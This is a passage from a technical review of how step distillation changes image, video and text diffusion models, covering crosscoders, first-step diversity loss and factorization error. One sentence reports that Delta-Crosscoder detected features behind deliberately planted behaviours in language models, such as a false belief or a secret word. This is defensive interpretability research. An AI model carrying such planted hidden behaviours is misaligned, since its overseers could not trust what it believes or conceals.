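If objectives change students in different ways, the differences should be detectable afterwards. Mu looked for them in the probe of 23 models, published in July 2026, using disturbances at six strengths from 0.05 to 1. For each strength and each place (text encoding, input or output), the score is

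R = shift from a constant offset / larger of the shifts from added randomness and rescaling

The shift is the change in the images, measured with the Inception classifier. A ratio above 1 means the model is especially sensitive to the constant offset.

The clearest result is at the input, where the ratio at the weakest strength was higher for models that predict velocity (also called rectified-flow models) than for teachers that predict noise. It was 13.01 for Stable Diffusion 3.5, 8.88 for its adversarially trained four-step student, and 2.17 and 2.03 for the two FLUX models. Among the noise-predicting teachers, it was 0.65 for Stable Diffusion 1.5 and 0.61 for PixArt. The text encoder is unlikely to explain the difference, because PixArt uses the same type of large encoder as Stable Diffusion 3.5.

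Testing at one strength isn't enough to identify the pattern, though. A consistency student of PixArt scored 9.53 at the weakest strength, higher than the Stable Diffusion 3.5 student, but dropped below 1 by strength 0.2. Mu counts the pattern as present only when the score stays above 1 over several strengths, as it did for the rectified-flow models.

The sensitivity signature survives adversarial distillation, but this may be weak evidence that the teacher's concepts survive too. The student still predicts velocity, as its teacher did, and that output format alone could produce the signature. A useful comparison would be a velocity-predicting model trained from scratch to work in four steps. If it showed the same signature, the student would not need to have inherited it from the teacher.

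Disturbing the output revealed more about the training objective. At strength 0.5, the adversarial student had the lowest ratio among the four-step students, by a clear margin for Stable Diffusion 1.5 (0.60, against 0.77 for the next lowest) but barely for SDXL (0.66 against 0.68). Some students trained on segments of the trajectory, including consistency students, instead had a spike in the ratio at weak strengths. The spike reached 4.37 in the PixArt student and 2.60 in one student distilled from Stable Diffusion 1.5. The SDXL student had the spike at eight steps but not at four.

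Mu tested most students with a single random seed, and 15 of the 18 were U-Nets. All the rectified-flow students were trained with an adversarial loss, so it is unknown whether the input signature survives other objectives. FLUX.1-dev is also an awkward choice of teacher, because it was itself distilled to apply guidance in a single pass. The probe treats the network as a black box, so it can't locate the changes an objective makes inside it.

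### How crosscoders compare two models

A crosscoder opens the box. It is a sparse autoencoder trained on two or more models at once, so that a single dictionary covers all of them. For a teacher T and a student S that receive the same input, it computes one list of coefficients from both activations and then rebuilds each activation separately:

z = σ(W_T·h_T + W_S·h_S + b)

h′_T = D_T·z and h′_S = D_S·z

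Every feature therefore has one coefficient but two dictionary vectors, d_T and d_S. Their lengths indicate which model uses the feature:

student's share = |d_S| / (|d_S| + |d_T|)

A share of about 0.5 means both models use the feature equally. If the feature's vector has length 1.9 in the student and 0.1 in the teacher, the share is 0.95 and the feature seems to belong to the student. Researchers studying distillation can use this share to separate inherited features from new ones.

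Unfortunately, the usual way of training crosscoders can make shared features look new. Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning*, traced the problem to the penalty that keeps most coefficients at zero:

penalty = z·(|d_T| + |d_S|)

If the teacher uses a feature only weakly, the crosscoder can lower its total loss by shrinking d_T to zero, even though this makes the reconstruction slightly worse. The feature then appears to belong only to the student. The crosscoder can also split one shared concept into a teacher-only feature and a student-only feature that are always active together, because the penalty is the same with or without the split.

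Minder and colleagues compared a small language model, Gemma 2 2B, with its chat-tuned version using a crosscoder, which learns one set of features for both models. The standard crosscoder assigned 3,176 features to the chat model alone, but most of them were affected by one of two faults. The crosscoder's sparsity penalty can hide a feature's presence in the base model, or it can split a concept that both models share into separate features. The researchers replaced the penalty with a fixed average number of active features per input, so splitting a concept takes up a place that another feature could use.

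They confirmed the improvement by adding supposedly chat-specific features to the base model's activations and running the rest of the chat model on the result. With the new design, the more chat-specific half of the features closed 50% of the gap between the two models over the first few words of a reply, compared with 6% for the other half. With the old penalty, ranking the features by vector length was useless.

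A crosscoder still can't distinguish a feature that training created from an old one that now activates on different inputs. It can also miss small changes. Kassem, Jiralerspong and colleagues (2026) point out in *Delta-Crosscoder* that a rarely active feature contributes little to the reconstruction error, so the dictionary's limited places go to frequently active features that both models share. Their version adds a loss for reconstructing the difference between the two models' activations, and reserves most of the dictionary for that difference. It found features behind deliberately planted behaviours, such as a false belief or a secret word, which earlier crosscoders had missed.

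### What ordinary distillation changes in language models

Researchers have used crosscoders to study only ordinary distillation, in which a language model learns from a stronger one. The two studies below did not remove any steps, and their models write out their reasoning both before and after training, so the results are at most a hint about step distillation.

In *Towards Understanding Distilled Reasoning Models*, Baek and Tegmark (2025) compared Qwen models of three sizes with versions trained on reasoning written by DeepSeek-R1, a much larger model. Most of the 32,768 features were shared between the original and distilled models. Those specific to the distilled models included features for doubting a line of reasoning, often at the word "wait", and for checking a calculation. The largest model, with 14 billion parameters, seemed to have more features of its own than the smaller ones.

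Some of these features may not be new, because they were found using the penalty that Minder and colleagues criticise. The interventions are more reliable evidence. Switching off reasoning features made words such as "wait" much less likely in the distilled model and had little effect in the base model. Strengthening one feature made the distilled model generate very long reasoning about 5 − 1. The distilled models clearly use these features in a way the base models don't, whether or not training created them.

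*Understanding On-Policy Distillation* (Yu, Ye and colleagues, 2026) reports a different result for on-policy distillation, in which the student generates its own answers and the teacher scores every token. For each of three teachers, the team trained crosscoders on the teacher, the student before distillation and the student after it. They found no features unique to the trained student. Two of the teachers had 42 and 30 features, respectively, that the student barely shared before distillation, and it shared them no more afterwards.

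To find out whether the student used its old features differently, they needed a way around the crosscoder's single list of coefficients. Their solution, the swap readout, places one version of the student in both student inputs and leaves the teacher's input alone:

W_before·h + W_after·h = (W_before + W_after)·h

Yu and colleagues do this once with the activation from before training and once with the one from after, so any change in the coefficients must come from the student. For more than 98% of the frequently used features, how often they were active changed by no more than 20%. With one teacher, the exceptions included a feature for "wait", which became active 35% less often, almost matching its frequency in the teacher. They conclude that this training mostly adjusts how much the student uses the features it already has.

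For one teacher, that conclusion was almost guaranteed because the student's predictions hardly changed. The finding of no new features is also less certain because, as Kassem and colleagues warn, a standard crosscoder tends to miss rare new features.

Whether a student gains features may depend more on how much the copied material differs from what the student already does than on copying itself. Baek and Tegmark's models copied text that another model had written and seem to have gained features, while Yu and colleagues' student was scored on its own output and reused the features it had. The freezing experiments showed a similar pattern in image models, where students needed new filters to copy the teacher's outputs but not when they were trained on judgments of their own images. But Yu and colleagues also trained a student to copy its teacher's written answers before the scoring began,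 and this added no features, so copying alone doesn't explain the difference.

### The comparison that is still missing

As of early December 2026, no one seems to have published a crosscoder trained on an image model and its step-distilled student. The published ones compare language models, sometimes very different ones. For example, *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders* (2026) pairs Llama with Qwen. Nothing in the method obviously prevents training one on an image model and its student, and *Transcoder Adapters for Reasoning-Model Diffing* (2026) notes that crosscoders work for any set of related models.

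The main difficulty is choosing which activations to pair. A crosscoder needs both models to process the same input, and a one-step student receives only pure noise, so the natural match is its teacher's first step. But the teacher produces most texture in later steps, while the student has to produce it in its only pass. The student's texture features might therefore look new even if the teacher uses the same ones at step 40. A four-step student would be better because both models can be given the same partly noised image at each of its four noise levels. Both would also need the same guidance.

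SDXL would be a good model to start with because engineers have distilled the same original weights in at least four ways. Researchers could train one crosscoder on SDXL, Turbo, Lightning, LCM and DMD2, then adapt the swap readout to show which of SDXL's features each student uses more or less often. If Zheng and Yang are right about copying, LCM should have more features of its own than Turbo. If the adapter results hold here instead, the models should share nearly all their features, and the students should differ mainly in how strongly they use them.

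## What the distilled model settles in its first step

The adapter experiments suggest that distilled image models keep most of their teacher's concepts, but the models often produce a narrower range of pictures. For the same prompt and different random seeds, which set the starting noise, SDXL varies the composition, while its students tend to repeat it. Gandikota and Bau compared both models' predictions of the clean image at every step and traced this loss of variety to the student's first step.

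### Watching the predicted picture

SDXL predicts noise rather than velocity, so its clean-image prediction has a slightly different formula:

clean prediction = (x_t − √(1 − a_t)·predicted noise) / √a_t

Here a_t measures how much of the image remains at that noise level, from nearly 0 at the start of generation to nearly 1 at the end. The formula subtracts all the noise the network currently predicts and rescales the rest.

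In one example, the prompt asked for a dog and a cat on a sofa, but SDXL's finished picture contained only a dog. The intermediate prediction at step 10 included a cat's face, which later disappeared. This prediction shows that the word "cat" had an effect, which an analyst might miss by looking only at the finished picture, and that the cause of the failure probably lies in the later steps. A one-step model could lose the cat too, but its sampler would produce no intermediate prediction to examine.

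Gandikota and Bau describe this as the model changing its mind. More cautiously, the prediction may be an average of the pictures still possible at that step, so a cat's face may appear because some of those pictures contain a cat. Restarting the run several times from that step, with a little fresh noise each time, would help to distinguish between these explanations. If some of the finished pictures contained a cat, the outcome was still open at that step.

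An experiment on 10,000 COCO captions measured when the overall structure becomes fixed by comparing each prediction with the finished image. It used DreamSim, a learned measure of how similar two pictures look to people. The distilled models established most of the structure in one step, while SDXL needed about 30% of its steps, or 15 steps in a 50-step run.

The contrast is smaller when measured as a share of the run, because one step is 25% of a four-step run. It is better to compare the two models at the same noise level. From pure noise, the student's prediction already resembles the final picture, while the teacher's is still a blur.

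The teacher may already have settled part of the image despite that blur, since Tinaz and colleagues could read a rough layout from Stable Diffusion's activations at the first step. The 30% figure therefore marks when the structure becomes visible, which may be well after the network has begun to settle it.

Undistilled video models also settle some things early, though distillation makes this visible sooner. In *Video Models Reason Early*, Newman, Zhu and Russakovsky (2026) had Wan2.2 generate videos of a character walking through a maze. On small mazes, the map of where movement occurred in the predicted video was 93% similar to the final map by step 5 of 40. When they added fresh noise to a prediction and resumed the run, the route changed by at most 25% on their measure, compared with 68% between different seeds. They conclude that the starting noise largely determines the route.

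### Replacing the student's first step

If the student's first step causes the loss of variety, replacing it should bring the variety back. Gandikota and Bau tested this by running SDXL for the first step and its distribution-matching student, DMD2, for the other three. They also tried skipping the student's first step.

| Sampler | FID on COCO (lower is better) | Average difference between seeds (DreamSim) | Seconds per image |
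|---|---|---|---|
| SDXL, 50 steps | 12.74 | 0.337 | 9.22 |
| Student, 4 steps | 15.52 | 0.264 | 0.64 |
| SDXL for step 1, student for steps 2–4 | 10.79 | 0.350 | 0.64 |
| Student without its first step | 10.12 | – | 0.53 |

FID covers images from many prompts, while the DreamSim column compares 100 images made from the same prompt, averaged over five prompts. A model can cover the whole dataset well and still give nearly the same picture for every seed. *Manifold-Constrained Noise Optimization for Diverse Diffusion Sampling* (2026) also makes this distinction. The swap improved both scores. With it, images were more varied than SDXL's for three of the five prompts, but not for a sunset beach or a person.

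The swap shows that the student's first step restricts variety and that its later steps can produce varied images from a different starting state. It does not show that the teacher's first step supplies the missing variety, because skipping the first step without using the teacher gave an even better FID, although the images matched their prompts slightly less well. The swap also worked best with the teacher's guidance near zero. A single teacher step from pure noise moves towards a blurry average, so it can contribute little to the composition of any particular image. The student's second step probably determines the composition instead, since more of the variation in the starting noise has survived at that point.

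A later experiment used a closer match to the teacher's real trajectory. Tang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *A First-Step Bias Restores Lost Diversity in Diffusion Model Distillation*, replaced the first step of a four-step Stable Diffusion 3 student with the seven teacher steps that cover the same range of noise. They scored variety as

variety = 1 − average cosine similarity between images from different seeds

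using image features from a vision model called DINOv3. The swap raised the score from 0.214 to 0.312, above the full teacher's 0.269, and increased it for 98 of 100 prompts. Replacing later steps as well added little, since the first accounted for 91% of the total gain. The first step only takes the noise level from 1 to about 0.9, so small differences in a state that is still nine-tenths noise can determine much of the variation in the finished pictures.

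### A small correction inside the network

ReSeed, a method from Tang and colleagues, comes closer to showing what goes wrong inside the network than swapping whole steps can. It leaves the student's weights unchanged and adds fixed vectors to the output of each transformer block during the first step. They trained these vectors to make the student's first step end where the teacher's seven steps do. The vectors contain 72,192 numbers, about 0.004% of the student's parameter count, and they raised the variety score from 0.214 to 0.294.

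Every prompt and seed gets the same vectors, so the vectors can't contain instructions for particular pictures. The student's original weights must still be able to turn different noise into different compositions. Random vectors barely raised variety, to 0.219, and reversing the trained ones lowered it to 0.182, so the direction of the correction matters. The collapse in this student looks more like a small, systematic error in the first pass than a lost ability to produce varied compositions.

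ReSeed also closed 90% of the gap between FLUX.1-dev and a four-step student, but only 56% of the gap for a video model. It slightly worsened the match between picture and prompt in the Stable Diffusion 3 models. Tang and colleagues didn't test U-Nets, so we don't know whether the correction would work in SDXL's students, though the first-step swap does.

### Why settling early need not mean settling on the same picture

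A one-step generator has to settle its entire output at once, but it could still turn different noise inputs into different compositions. Settling the composition early therefore can't alone explain the loss of variety. The training objective seems to matter more.

Distribution matching aims to reduce the divergence between the student's images and the teacher's:

divergence = average over the student's images of log(p_student / p_teacher)

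Here p is the probability of an image under each model. The loss rises when the student makes an image that is unlikely under the teacher, but kinds of image that the student never makes don't enter the average. The student can therefore get a low loss by making only a few kinds of image that are likely under the teacher.

Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Visualizing Distribution Coverage in Generative Diffusion Models*, tested the effect of the objective by giving models many attempts at each prompt. If one attempt succeeds with probability q, the chance of at least one success in k attempts is

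1 − (1 − q)^k

Suppose a student succeeds 90% of the time on half the prompts and never on the others, while its teacher succeeds 30% of the time on every prompt. With one attempt per prompt, the student succeeds on an average of 45% of prompts and the teacher on 30%. If each gets eight attempts per prompt, the teacher succeeds at least once on about 94% of prompts, compared with 50% for the student. Tests that draw a single image per prompt can therefore hide the student's complete failure on half of them.

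Across five pairs of models and four benchmarks, every student did better than its teacher when each had one attempt, but the teacher caught up within 256 attempts in 16 of the 20 comparisons. All four exceptions involved LCM, the consistency student of SDXL. These pairs differ in more than their training objectives, so Wang, Wu and colleagues also distilled FLUX.1-dev into the same four-step architecture in three ways. The distribution-matching student lost variety as training went on, and the adversarial student stayed below its teacher throughout. The student trained with MeanFlow's objective kept its variety. Stronger guidance made the distribution-matching student lose more variety, but it lost some even at a guidance setting of 1.

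These results limit how far the explanation based on SDXL and DMD2 applies to other students. But they cover only finished images, so they don't show whether the MeanFlow student settles its composition later or just settles on a wider range of compositions.

If distribution matching makes the first step's outputs less varied, excluding that step from it during training should preserve variety. Wu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Diversity-Preserved Distribution Matching Distillation for Fast Visual Synthesis*, trained the first step to aim at the state the teacher reaches after five steps, and used distribution matching only for the remaining steps. They also stopped that loss's gradients from flowing back through the first step. When they let the gradients through, variety fell early in training, while the images scored better on human preference.

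For Stable Diffusion 3.5, the teacher scored 0.240 for variety, ordinary distribution matching 0.137 and the new method 0.179. The new method therefore recovered about 40% of the variety that ordinary distribution matching lost, and nearly 60% for SDXL. Tang and colleagues trained their own versions with different settings and found that the method produced more variety than the teacher, so the size of the benefit is uncertain. Wu and colleagues themselves warn that decisions affecting variety may be spread over several steps, especially with difficult prompts or strong guidance.

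### Alternatives that appear and vanish

The cat is only one example, but there are many more in video models. Wang, Cai and colleagues (*Demystifying Video Reasoning*, 2026) decoded the predictions of the clean video made by a Wan2.2 model tuned on visual puzzles. Early predictions for one maze showed a robot taking both the upper and the lower route, and the upper one later faded. For a puzzle about a repeating pattern of sizes, circles of different sizes appeared on top of one another before only one remained. They inspected 200 examples by hand and found overlapping solutions like these in 72%.

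They interpret this as the model exploring several answers and discarding the bad ones, though an average over possible outcomes would look much the same, as with the cat. They reply that blur wouldn't produce such coherent candidates, and that the puzzle-tuned model shows more of them than ordinary video models do. But an average over a few coherent solutions would also contain coherent candidates, and tuning on puzzles would make such solutions more common. The pictures are useful to an analyst because they show which outcomes remain possible, even if the network never compares them.

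There is also little evidence that the later steps correct mistakes. *VGI-Bench* (2026) decoded intermediate states from four video models and found that the visible solution sometimes changed during generation, but almost never to a correct one. A record of the steps may therefore usually show an early wrong answer persisting, and sometimes show another wrong answer replacing it.

Wang, Cai and colleagues also tried a version distilled to four steps. In some tasks the first step removed so much noise that the overlapping solutions became hard to see, and the overall score fell from 0.685 to 0.605. They built this version by combining an adapter for puzzles with one for speed, each at half strength. Weakening the puzzle adapter could itself have lowered the score, so the fall isn't clear evidence that the model needs to explore.

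Early predictions can still be useful after distillation. Newman and colleagues used them to screen many seeds and finish only the most promising. With an eight-step distilled version of HunyuanVideo-1.5, this raised success on small mazes from 38% to 51% with the same 80 passes. They also suggest that distillation makes models break the rules of the maze more often, because rule-breaking caused 77.5% of the distilled model's failures on small mazes and 32.5% of Wan2.2's. But these are different models, so attributing the difference to distillation would require a comparison with the undistilled HunyuanVideo.

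### One decisive pass

In a distribution-matching student, most of the computation that determines composition seems to happen in the first pass, so an analyst studying how a composition forms has only one set of activations to record. With ReSeed, the analyst could run the student with and without the added vectors, keeping the weights, prompts and noise the same, to find the block where the activations for different seeds begin to converge.

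*STRIDE* (2026) points out that the teacher can't take the first step for a one-step student, because that would leave no steps for the student. It instead disturbs the features inside the single pass to increase variety. *TWIST* (2026) changes the coarse, low-frequency part of the starting noise, guided by samples from the teacher. Both methods still let an analyst test what determines the composition, but neither provides a sequence of predicted pictures.

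If a one-step student leaves out a requested cat, an analyst can't tell from the output whether a cat was ever likely to appear. Decoding pictures from each layer, as Asiimwe and colleagues did, might help. An analyst could collect outputs that lack a requested animal, decode the earlier layers, and check whether the animal appears there more often than in runs whose prompts didn't mention it.

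## Diffusion language models with many and few decoding steps

A half-finished text contains real words, while a half-finished picture may be a blur. Masked diffusion language models usually keep each word once they fill it in, so their steps leave a readable record. If "New" appears at step 3 and "York" at step 9, a reader can tell that the model had already chosen the city at step 3. A student that fills both blanks at once leaves no record of when it made that choice.

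Researchers have studied the internals of many-step diffusion language models in some detail, but have hardly examined those of distilled ones. Most of the evidence about text distillation comes from model outputs and theory.

### Features in blank and filled positions

In *DLM-Scope*, Wang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) trained sparse autoencoders (SAEs) on two large masked diffusion models, LLaDA (8 billion parameters) and Dream (7 billion). They blanked out a random share of each training text and ran the model on it once. At six depths in each model, they trained one SAE on the activations at blank positions and another on those at filled positions. Blank positions hold no word of their own, so anything specific in their activations must come from the surrounding text.

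To test the SAEs, the team replaced a layer's activations with the SAE's reconstruction and measured how much worse the model became at predicting the missing words:

change in loss = loss with the reconstruction − loss with the original activations

In ordinary language models, the change in loss is typically positive because the reconstruction loses information. In the early layers of the diffusion models Dream and LLaDA, it was sometimes negative when few features could be active, meaning that the reconstruction gave better predictions than the original activations. This effect was absent or much weaker in Qwen and LLaMA, the ordinary language models used for comparison.

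An SAE reconstruction that improves the model's predictions still changes them, so it isn't a faithful copy of what the layer does. The improvement may come from the SAE filtering out noise, but the cause is unknown. A better test of faithfulness would measure how much the predictions change, whether they improve or worsen. The reported explained variance also isn't comparable with the figures for image models, because it divides the error by the total squared size of the activations instead of their variation around the average.

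The features can also steer the text. Wang and colleagues generated text in 30 steps and added a chosen feature at every step. In Dream they added it at all positions, but in LLaDA only at the positions that were still blank. Their score combines the gain in the intended concept with 0.3 times the change in fluency. In the deepest layer they tested, Dream scored 0.38 or 0.29, depending on the SAE, while Qwen scored −0.02. At layer 14, however, Qwen scored highest, at 0.14, and Dream scored at most 0.11.

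Dream's advantage may come partly from repetition, because the feature can be added to the same position up to 30 times before the text is finished. A four-step student would allow only four additions, so a feature could look weaker in the student even if the network used it exactly as it did before distillation. A fair comparison would have to vary the strength of the additions as well as the number of steps.

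The SAEs mostly carried over from the base version of Dream to its instruction-tuned version. At five depths, from layer 1 to layer 23, an SAE trained on the base model did almost as well as one trained on the tuned model. At layer 27, the deepest, it did clearly worse. This resembles how features transfer between SDXL Turbo and SDXL, but instruction tuning doesn't reduce the number of steps. The drop at layer 27 suggests that the last layers are a good place to look for changes after distillation.

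Wang and colleagues also tracked Dream's features on 800 school maths problems, filling one token per step. The model solved 8% of the problems when the sampler filled the blanks in random order, and 56% or 59%, depending on the confidence measure, when it filled the most confident predictions first. In the confidence-based runs, features at blank positions changed more at the start and settled before the word appeared. Features in the deep layers kept changing after the word was in place. Three orderings are too few to show that this pattern causes the better results, but the feature changes do show that the visible text leaves out much of what happens between steps.

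### Reading predictions by layer and step

*Steering Without Breaking* (Zhou, Roy and Gangadharaiah, 2026) used the logit lens to read each layer's most likely token at every position and denoising step, then checked whether it matched the token in the finished text. It tested LLaDA, Dream and two much smaller models, MDLM and SEDD, which have 124 million parameters each. The table gives the share of matching tokens in MDLM, which has 12 blocks.

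| Block | First of 128 steps | Halfway | Last step |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.02% | 11.3% | 20.9% |
| 6 | 3.8% | 37.9% | 54.9% |
| 9 | 3.8% | 53.3% | 77.4% |
| 12 | 3.6% | 60.1% | 86.9% |

Agreement grows gradually with both depth and time, and SEDD shows the same pattern. Part of the growth over time is trivial, because the input contains more and more finished words, which the network only has to copy. At the remaining blanks, though, agreement in the last block rose from 3.6% at the first step to 53.1% at the final step.

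The 3.6% corresponds to the blurry first prediction in an image model, so a student that generates the whole text in one step can't just output its teacher's first-step prediction.

In the two large models, the matching tokens appeared abruptly, at layer 26 of 32 in LLaDA and layer 22 of 28 in Dream. Zhou and colleagues conclude that the earlier layers represent meaning but not yet particular words.

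Other measurements suggest that the computation is more gradual than the jump at layer 26 implies. *On the Importance of Hidden-State Refinement in Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) examined LLaDA on ten maths problems and found that its activations change smoothly from layer to layer. Zhou and colleagues' own linear probes distinguished positive from negative film reviews with 91.4% accuracy at layer 8 of LLaDA and 97.3% at layer 20. The jump may therefore mark the point where information takes a form that the output layer can use.

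MDLM shows how much that format matters. Its output layer normally takes the noise level as an input, and omitting it reduced the highest agreement from 87% to 8%, although the activations were the same. Finding nothing readable in the early layers of a distilled LLaDA would therefore not be evidence that distillation made them unreadable, since the same readout recovers little from those layers in the original.

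In MDLM, SAE features for a text's topic reached half of their total rise by step 22 of 1,024, or 2% of the run, while those for sentiment took until step 232. In Dream, features for topic, sentiment and style all emerged in the last quarter of the run. In LLaDA, most of the rise in sentiment features came in the first eighth of the run, while the rise in topic and style features was more spread out.

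Zhou and colleagues used these timings to decide when to steer. In all 12 combinations of model and attribute, an AI judge rated the text as more fluent when they concentrated steering on the steps where the attribute forms than when they steered equally throughout, with gains of 0.5% to 28.7%. A second measure of fluency got worse for LLaDA, which the team attributes to repetitive text distorting that measure. Still, the feature timings seem useful for control and not just a by-product of the growing text.

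A student distilled from MDLM to run in 16 steps would cover about 6% of the run in its first step. Half of the rise in topic features happens in the first 2%, so that step would probably determine much of the topic, as the first step does for composition in image students. Nobody seems to have measured whether this happens in text.

The student's training objective could also change which layers interventions work best in. MDLM and SEDD have the same architecture and training data but different losses. Steering sentiment worked better in MDLM's middle layers than in its later ones, and the reverse was true of SEDD. The two models were trained separately, though, whereas a student usually starts from its teacher's weights and may change less.

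### Why filling two blanks at once goes wrong

Suppose a text has two neighbouring blanks and only two ways to fill them, "New York" and "Los Angeles", each with probability 1/2. The correct probabilities are then 1/2 each for "New" and "Los" in the first blank, and 1/2 each for "York" and "Angeles" in the second.

If the sampler fills both blanks in the same step, it draws the two words independently:

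P(New York) = 1/2 × 1/2 = 1/4

P(Los Angeles) = 1/2 × 1/2 = 1/4

P(New Angeles) = 1/2 × 1/2 = 1/4

P(Los York) = 1/2 × 1/2 = 1/4

Half of the results are invalid, even though every probability the network supplied was correct. This is called factorization error. With two steps, the error disappears because the sampler first writes "New" in one blank, and the network then uses that visible word as input and gives "York" probability 1 in the other.

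Researchers measure the error by comparing the true probability of each pair with the product of the separate probabilities:

error = Σ P(pair)·log[P(pair) / (P(first word)·P(second word))]

For the two cities this is

2 × 1/2·log[(1/2) / (1/4)] = log 2 ≈ 0.693

The same quantity is called the mutual information between the two words, because it measures how much one word tells you about the other. In *Infinite Mask Diffusion for Few-Step Distillation*, Yoo, Kim and colleagues (2026) prove that a standard masked model can't have an error below

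P(both blanks filled in the same step) × mutual information

for any pair of blanks, given the rest of the text. Better training can't lower this limit, because the network has no way to express that the two words belong together.

More steps lower the share of invalid cities. If a sampler assigns each blank at random to one of M equal steps, two blanks share a step with probability 1/M, so the share of invalid cities is 1/(2M), or 50% in one step, 12.5% in four and about 3% in 16. But a long text has many related words. In *Simple Diffusion Language Models Are More Effective Few-Step Generators Than Reported*, Amin, Yin and Khanna (2026) calculate that even with 1,024 steps for 1,024 tokens, 63% of the tokens share their step with at least one other.

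A student can also reduce the error by favoring one city. If it gives both "New" and "York" a probability of 0.9, 82% of its outputs are valid cities, but 81% are New York and only 1% are the other city. A text student, like an image student, may therefore become more reliable but produce less varied outputs.

### Putting the choice into the blanks

To keep both cities possible and still match the words, the two positions must share a random choice before the sampler draws anything. A standard masked model can't provide this in one step because all the blanks have the same starting vector, the network is deterministic, and randomness enters only when the sampler draws each word separately.

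Yoo and colleagues solve this by adding random numbers to the blanks at the start:

input for a blank = usual vector for a blank + f(random numbers)

Here f is a small network trained with the rest of the model. Its layers let the positions exchange information, so their outputs can form a matching pair. Some random inputs would lead to New York and the others to Los Angeles. The team proves that such a network can have zero factorization error, but the proof doesn't guarantee that training will find one that does.

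The idea was tested on a task with only two valid outputs, 00 and 11. A standard masked model and one with random blanks were distilled by the same method, and 5,000 samples were drawn from each in a single step. The standard model produced a valid pair 49.8% of the time, about as often as random guessing would, while the model with random blanks did so 97.7% of the time. Both models used the two digits equally often overall, so the model with random blanks hadn't succeeded by always writing 00. Its factorization error was 0.082, compared with 0.693 for the standard model.

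The output probabilities confirm that the new model's choice comes from the random numbers. With one set of random numbers, the new model gave the digit 0 a probability of 98.2% in the first position and 100.0% in the second. With another set, it gave 0.6% and 0.4%. The standard model gave the digit 0 a probability of 49.7% in both positions.

In this toy task, distillation hides a decision. A model that fills one blank at a time writes the first digit into the text before the second appears, so anyone can read it at that point. The one-step student produces both digits at once, so it coordinates them inside the network.

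The random numbers determine the hidden decision, so an analyst can still study it by experiment, for example by rerunning the model with the random numbers changed at only one position and checking whether both digits flip. Activation patching could then locate the layer where the two positions begin to agree. Yoo and colleagues report only the output probabilities, so that layer is unknown.

The method also helps with real text, mainly when there are very few steps. The team scored samples by perplexity, which is lower when another language model assigns the text a higher probability. On a dataset of short texts, random blanks nearly halved the perplexity of two-step samples with one distillation method, and the advantage shrank as the number of steps grew. *Multi-Mask Diffusion Language Models for Few-Step Generation* (2026) also replaces the single kind of blank with randomly chosen ones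 and reports better few-step text after consistency distillation. The gains in both designs suggest that the lack of randomness at the input is an obstacle.

### Running the student slowly again

Many student models distilled to generate text in few steps still use identical mask tokens for the positions they haven't filled. Researchers can run such a student one token at a time, as its teacher normally runs, to see whether it still benefits from reading the text it has already generated.

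Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Few-Step Diffusion Language Models via Trajectory Self-Distillation*, distilled SDAR-4B-Chat, a model that writes text in blocks from left to right and uses masked diffusion within each block. They recorded the order in which this teacher filled the blanks in its own solutions, then trained students to predict the finished text from the partly filled states.

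Their full method, T3D, changes this training in two ways. It replaces the usual loss with one that concentrates the student on answers the teacher considers likely. It also adds a path-consistency loss, which gives each token the weight

(B − step + 1) / B

where B is the number of steps and "step" is the one at which the teacher filled that token. With four steps, the weights are 1, 0.75, 0.5 and 0.25. Early tokens count more because later ones depend on them.

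The next table gives the percentage of MATH500 problems solved with blocks of four tokens. MATH500 is a set of difficult school and competition maths problems. ReDi and dParallel are earlier distillation methods that train a model on the teacher's finished text but not on its intermediate states.

| Model | Four tokens per step | One token per step |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 13.8 | 68.0 |
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 39.0 | 60.2 |
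| ReDi | 25.4 | 50.4 |
| dParallel | 34.2 | 13.2 |
| T3D | 47.8 | 70.0 |

On maths, the dParallel student solved fewer problems when it took more steps than when it filled whole blocks at once, so it seems to have lost the ability to use a partly filled block. The loss isn't general, because the student still did better with more steps on HumanEval, a programming test. The T3D student kept the teacher's full-step accuracy on MATH500 and gained far more than the others at four tokens per step. Ordinary fine-tuning also helped a lot at that speed, which suggests that some of the improvement doesn't come from copying the teacher's steps.

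In a separate test on MATH500, Zhang and colleagues removed parts of the method and set each student back to decoding one token per step. The original model solved 68% of the problems. A student trained on the teacher's trajectories without the path-consistency loss solved 22%, and one trained with it solved 58%. The full method solved 69%, but only 12% without the path-consistency loss. They conclude that this loss helps preserve the original step-by-step behaviour.

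The 22% is doubtful, however. Another table in the same paper gives 57.4% for what appears to be the same plain trajectory training, very close to the 58% with the extra loss. The path-consistency loss also rewards the same predictions as the trajectory loss. At the paper's usual setting, it increases a token's weight by at most 20%, if the two losses use the same scale. Such a small change seems unlikely to add 36 percentage points. The contrast between dParallel and T3D doesn't depend on the 22% figure, and already shows that students can differ greatly in what they keep.

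The T3D student must still use the tokens it has just written, because the same weights solve 70% of the problems with one token per step and only 47.8% with four. Some step-by-step mechanism has therefore survived, but accuracy can't show whether it is the teacher's, since two networks can reach the same answer in different ways. Filling the blanks in the same order and making the same mistakes as the teacher would be stronger evidence, and having matching features would be the strongest. A collapse in accuracy like dParallel's suggests that an explanation of the teacher may not apply to the student, though a failure to write answers in the expected format could also lower the score.

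T3D doesn't add randomness to the blanks, so the limit that Yoo and colleagues proved still applies to it. Similarly, Zhang and colleagues point out about ReDi that training a model to jump from the blanks to the finished text can't reduce the factorization error of that jump, because every run starts from the same row of blanks. T3D instead reduces the error of jumps that start from partly filled text.

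Part of this improvement may come from the student dropping some of the alternative solutions its teacher would produce. At two tokens per step, the T3D student solved 66.0% of the MATH500 problems at least once in five attempts, compared with 81.9% for its teacher. With 20 attempts, the figures were 80.4% and 88.2%. The team takes the smaller gap as a sign that the student still explores different solutions, but it covers fewer of them than the teacher does.

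### A tuned teacher as the control

Distilled text models often appear to beat their teachers with far fewer steps. *IDLM* (2026) reports a perplexity of 32.75 for a 16-step student of MDLM and 41.29 for the teacher at 1,024 steps. Amin and colleagues found in September 2026 that changing the sampler can produce much of the same kind of improvement, so such gains don't by themselves show that distillation reorganised the network.

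They left MDLM's weights alone and sharpened its probabilities, which makes likely words likelier and unlikely words rarer:

new probability ∝ (old probability)^(1/temperature)

With the temperature lowered from 1 to 0.9 and less precise random numbers, MDLM had a perplexity of 41.3 at 64 steps, whereas the standard sampler still had a perplexity of 107.1 at 1,024 steps. Using less precise random numbers has a similar effect to lowering the temperature because very rare words almost never come up.

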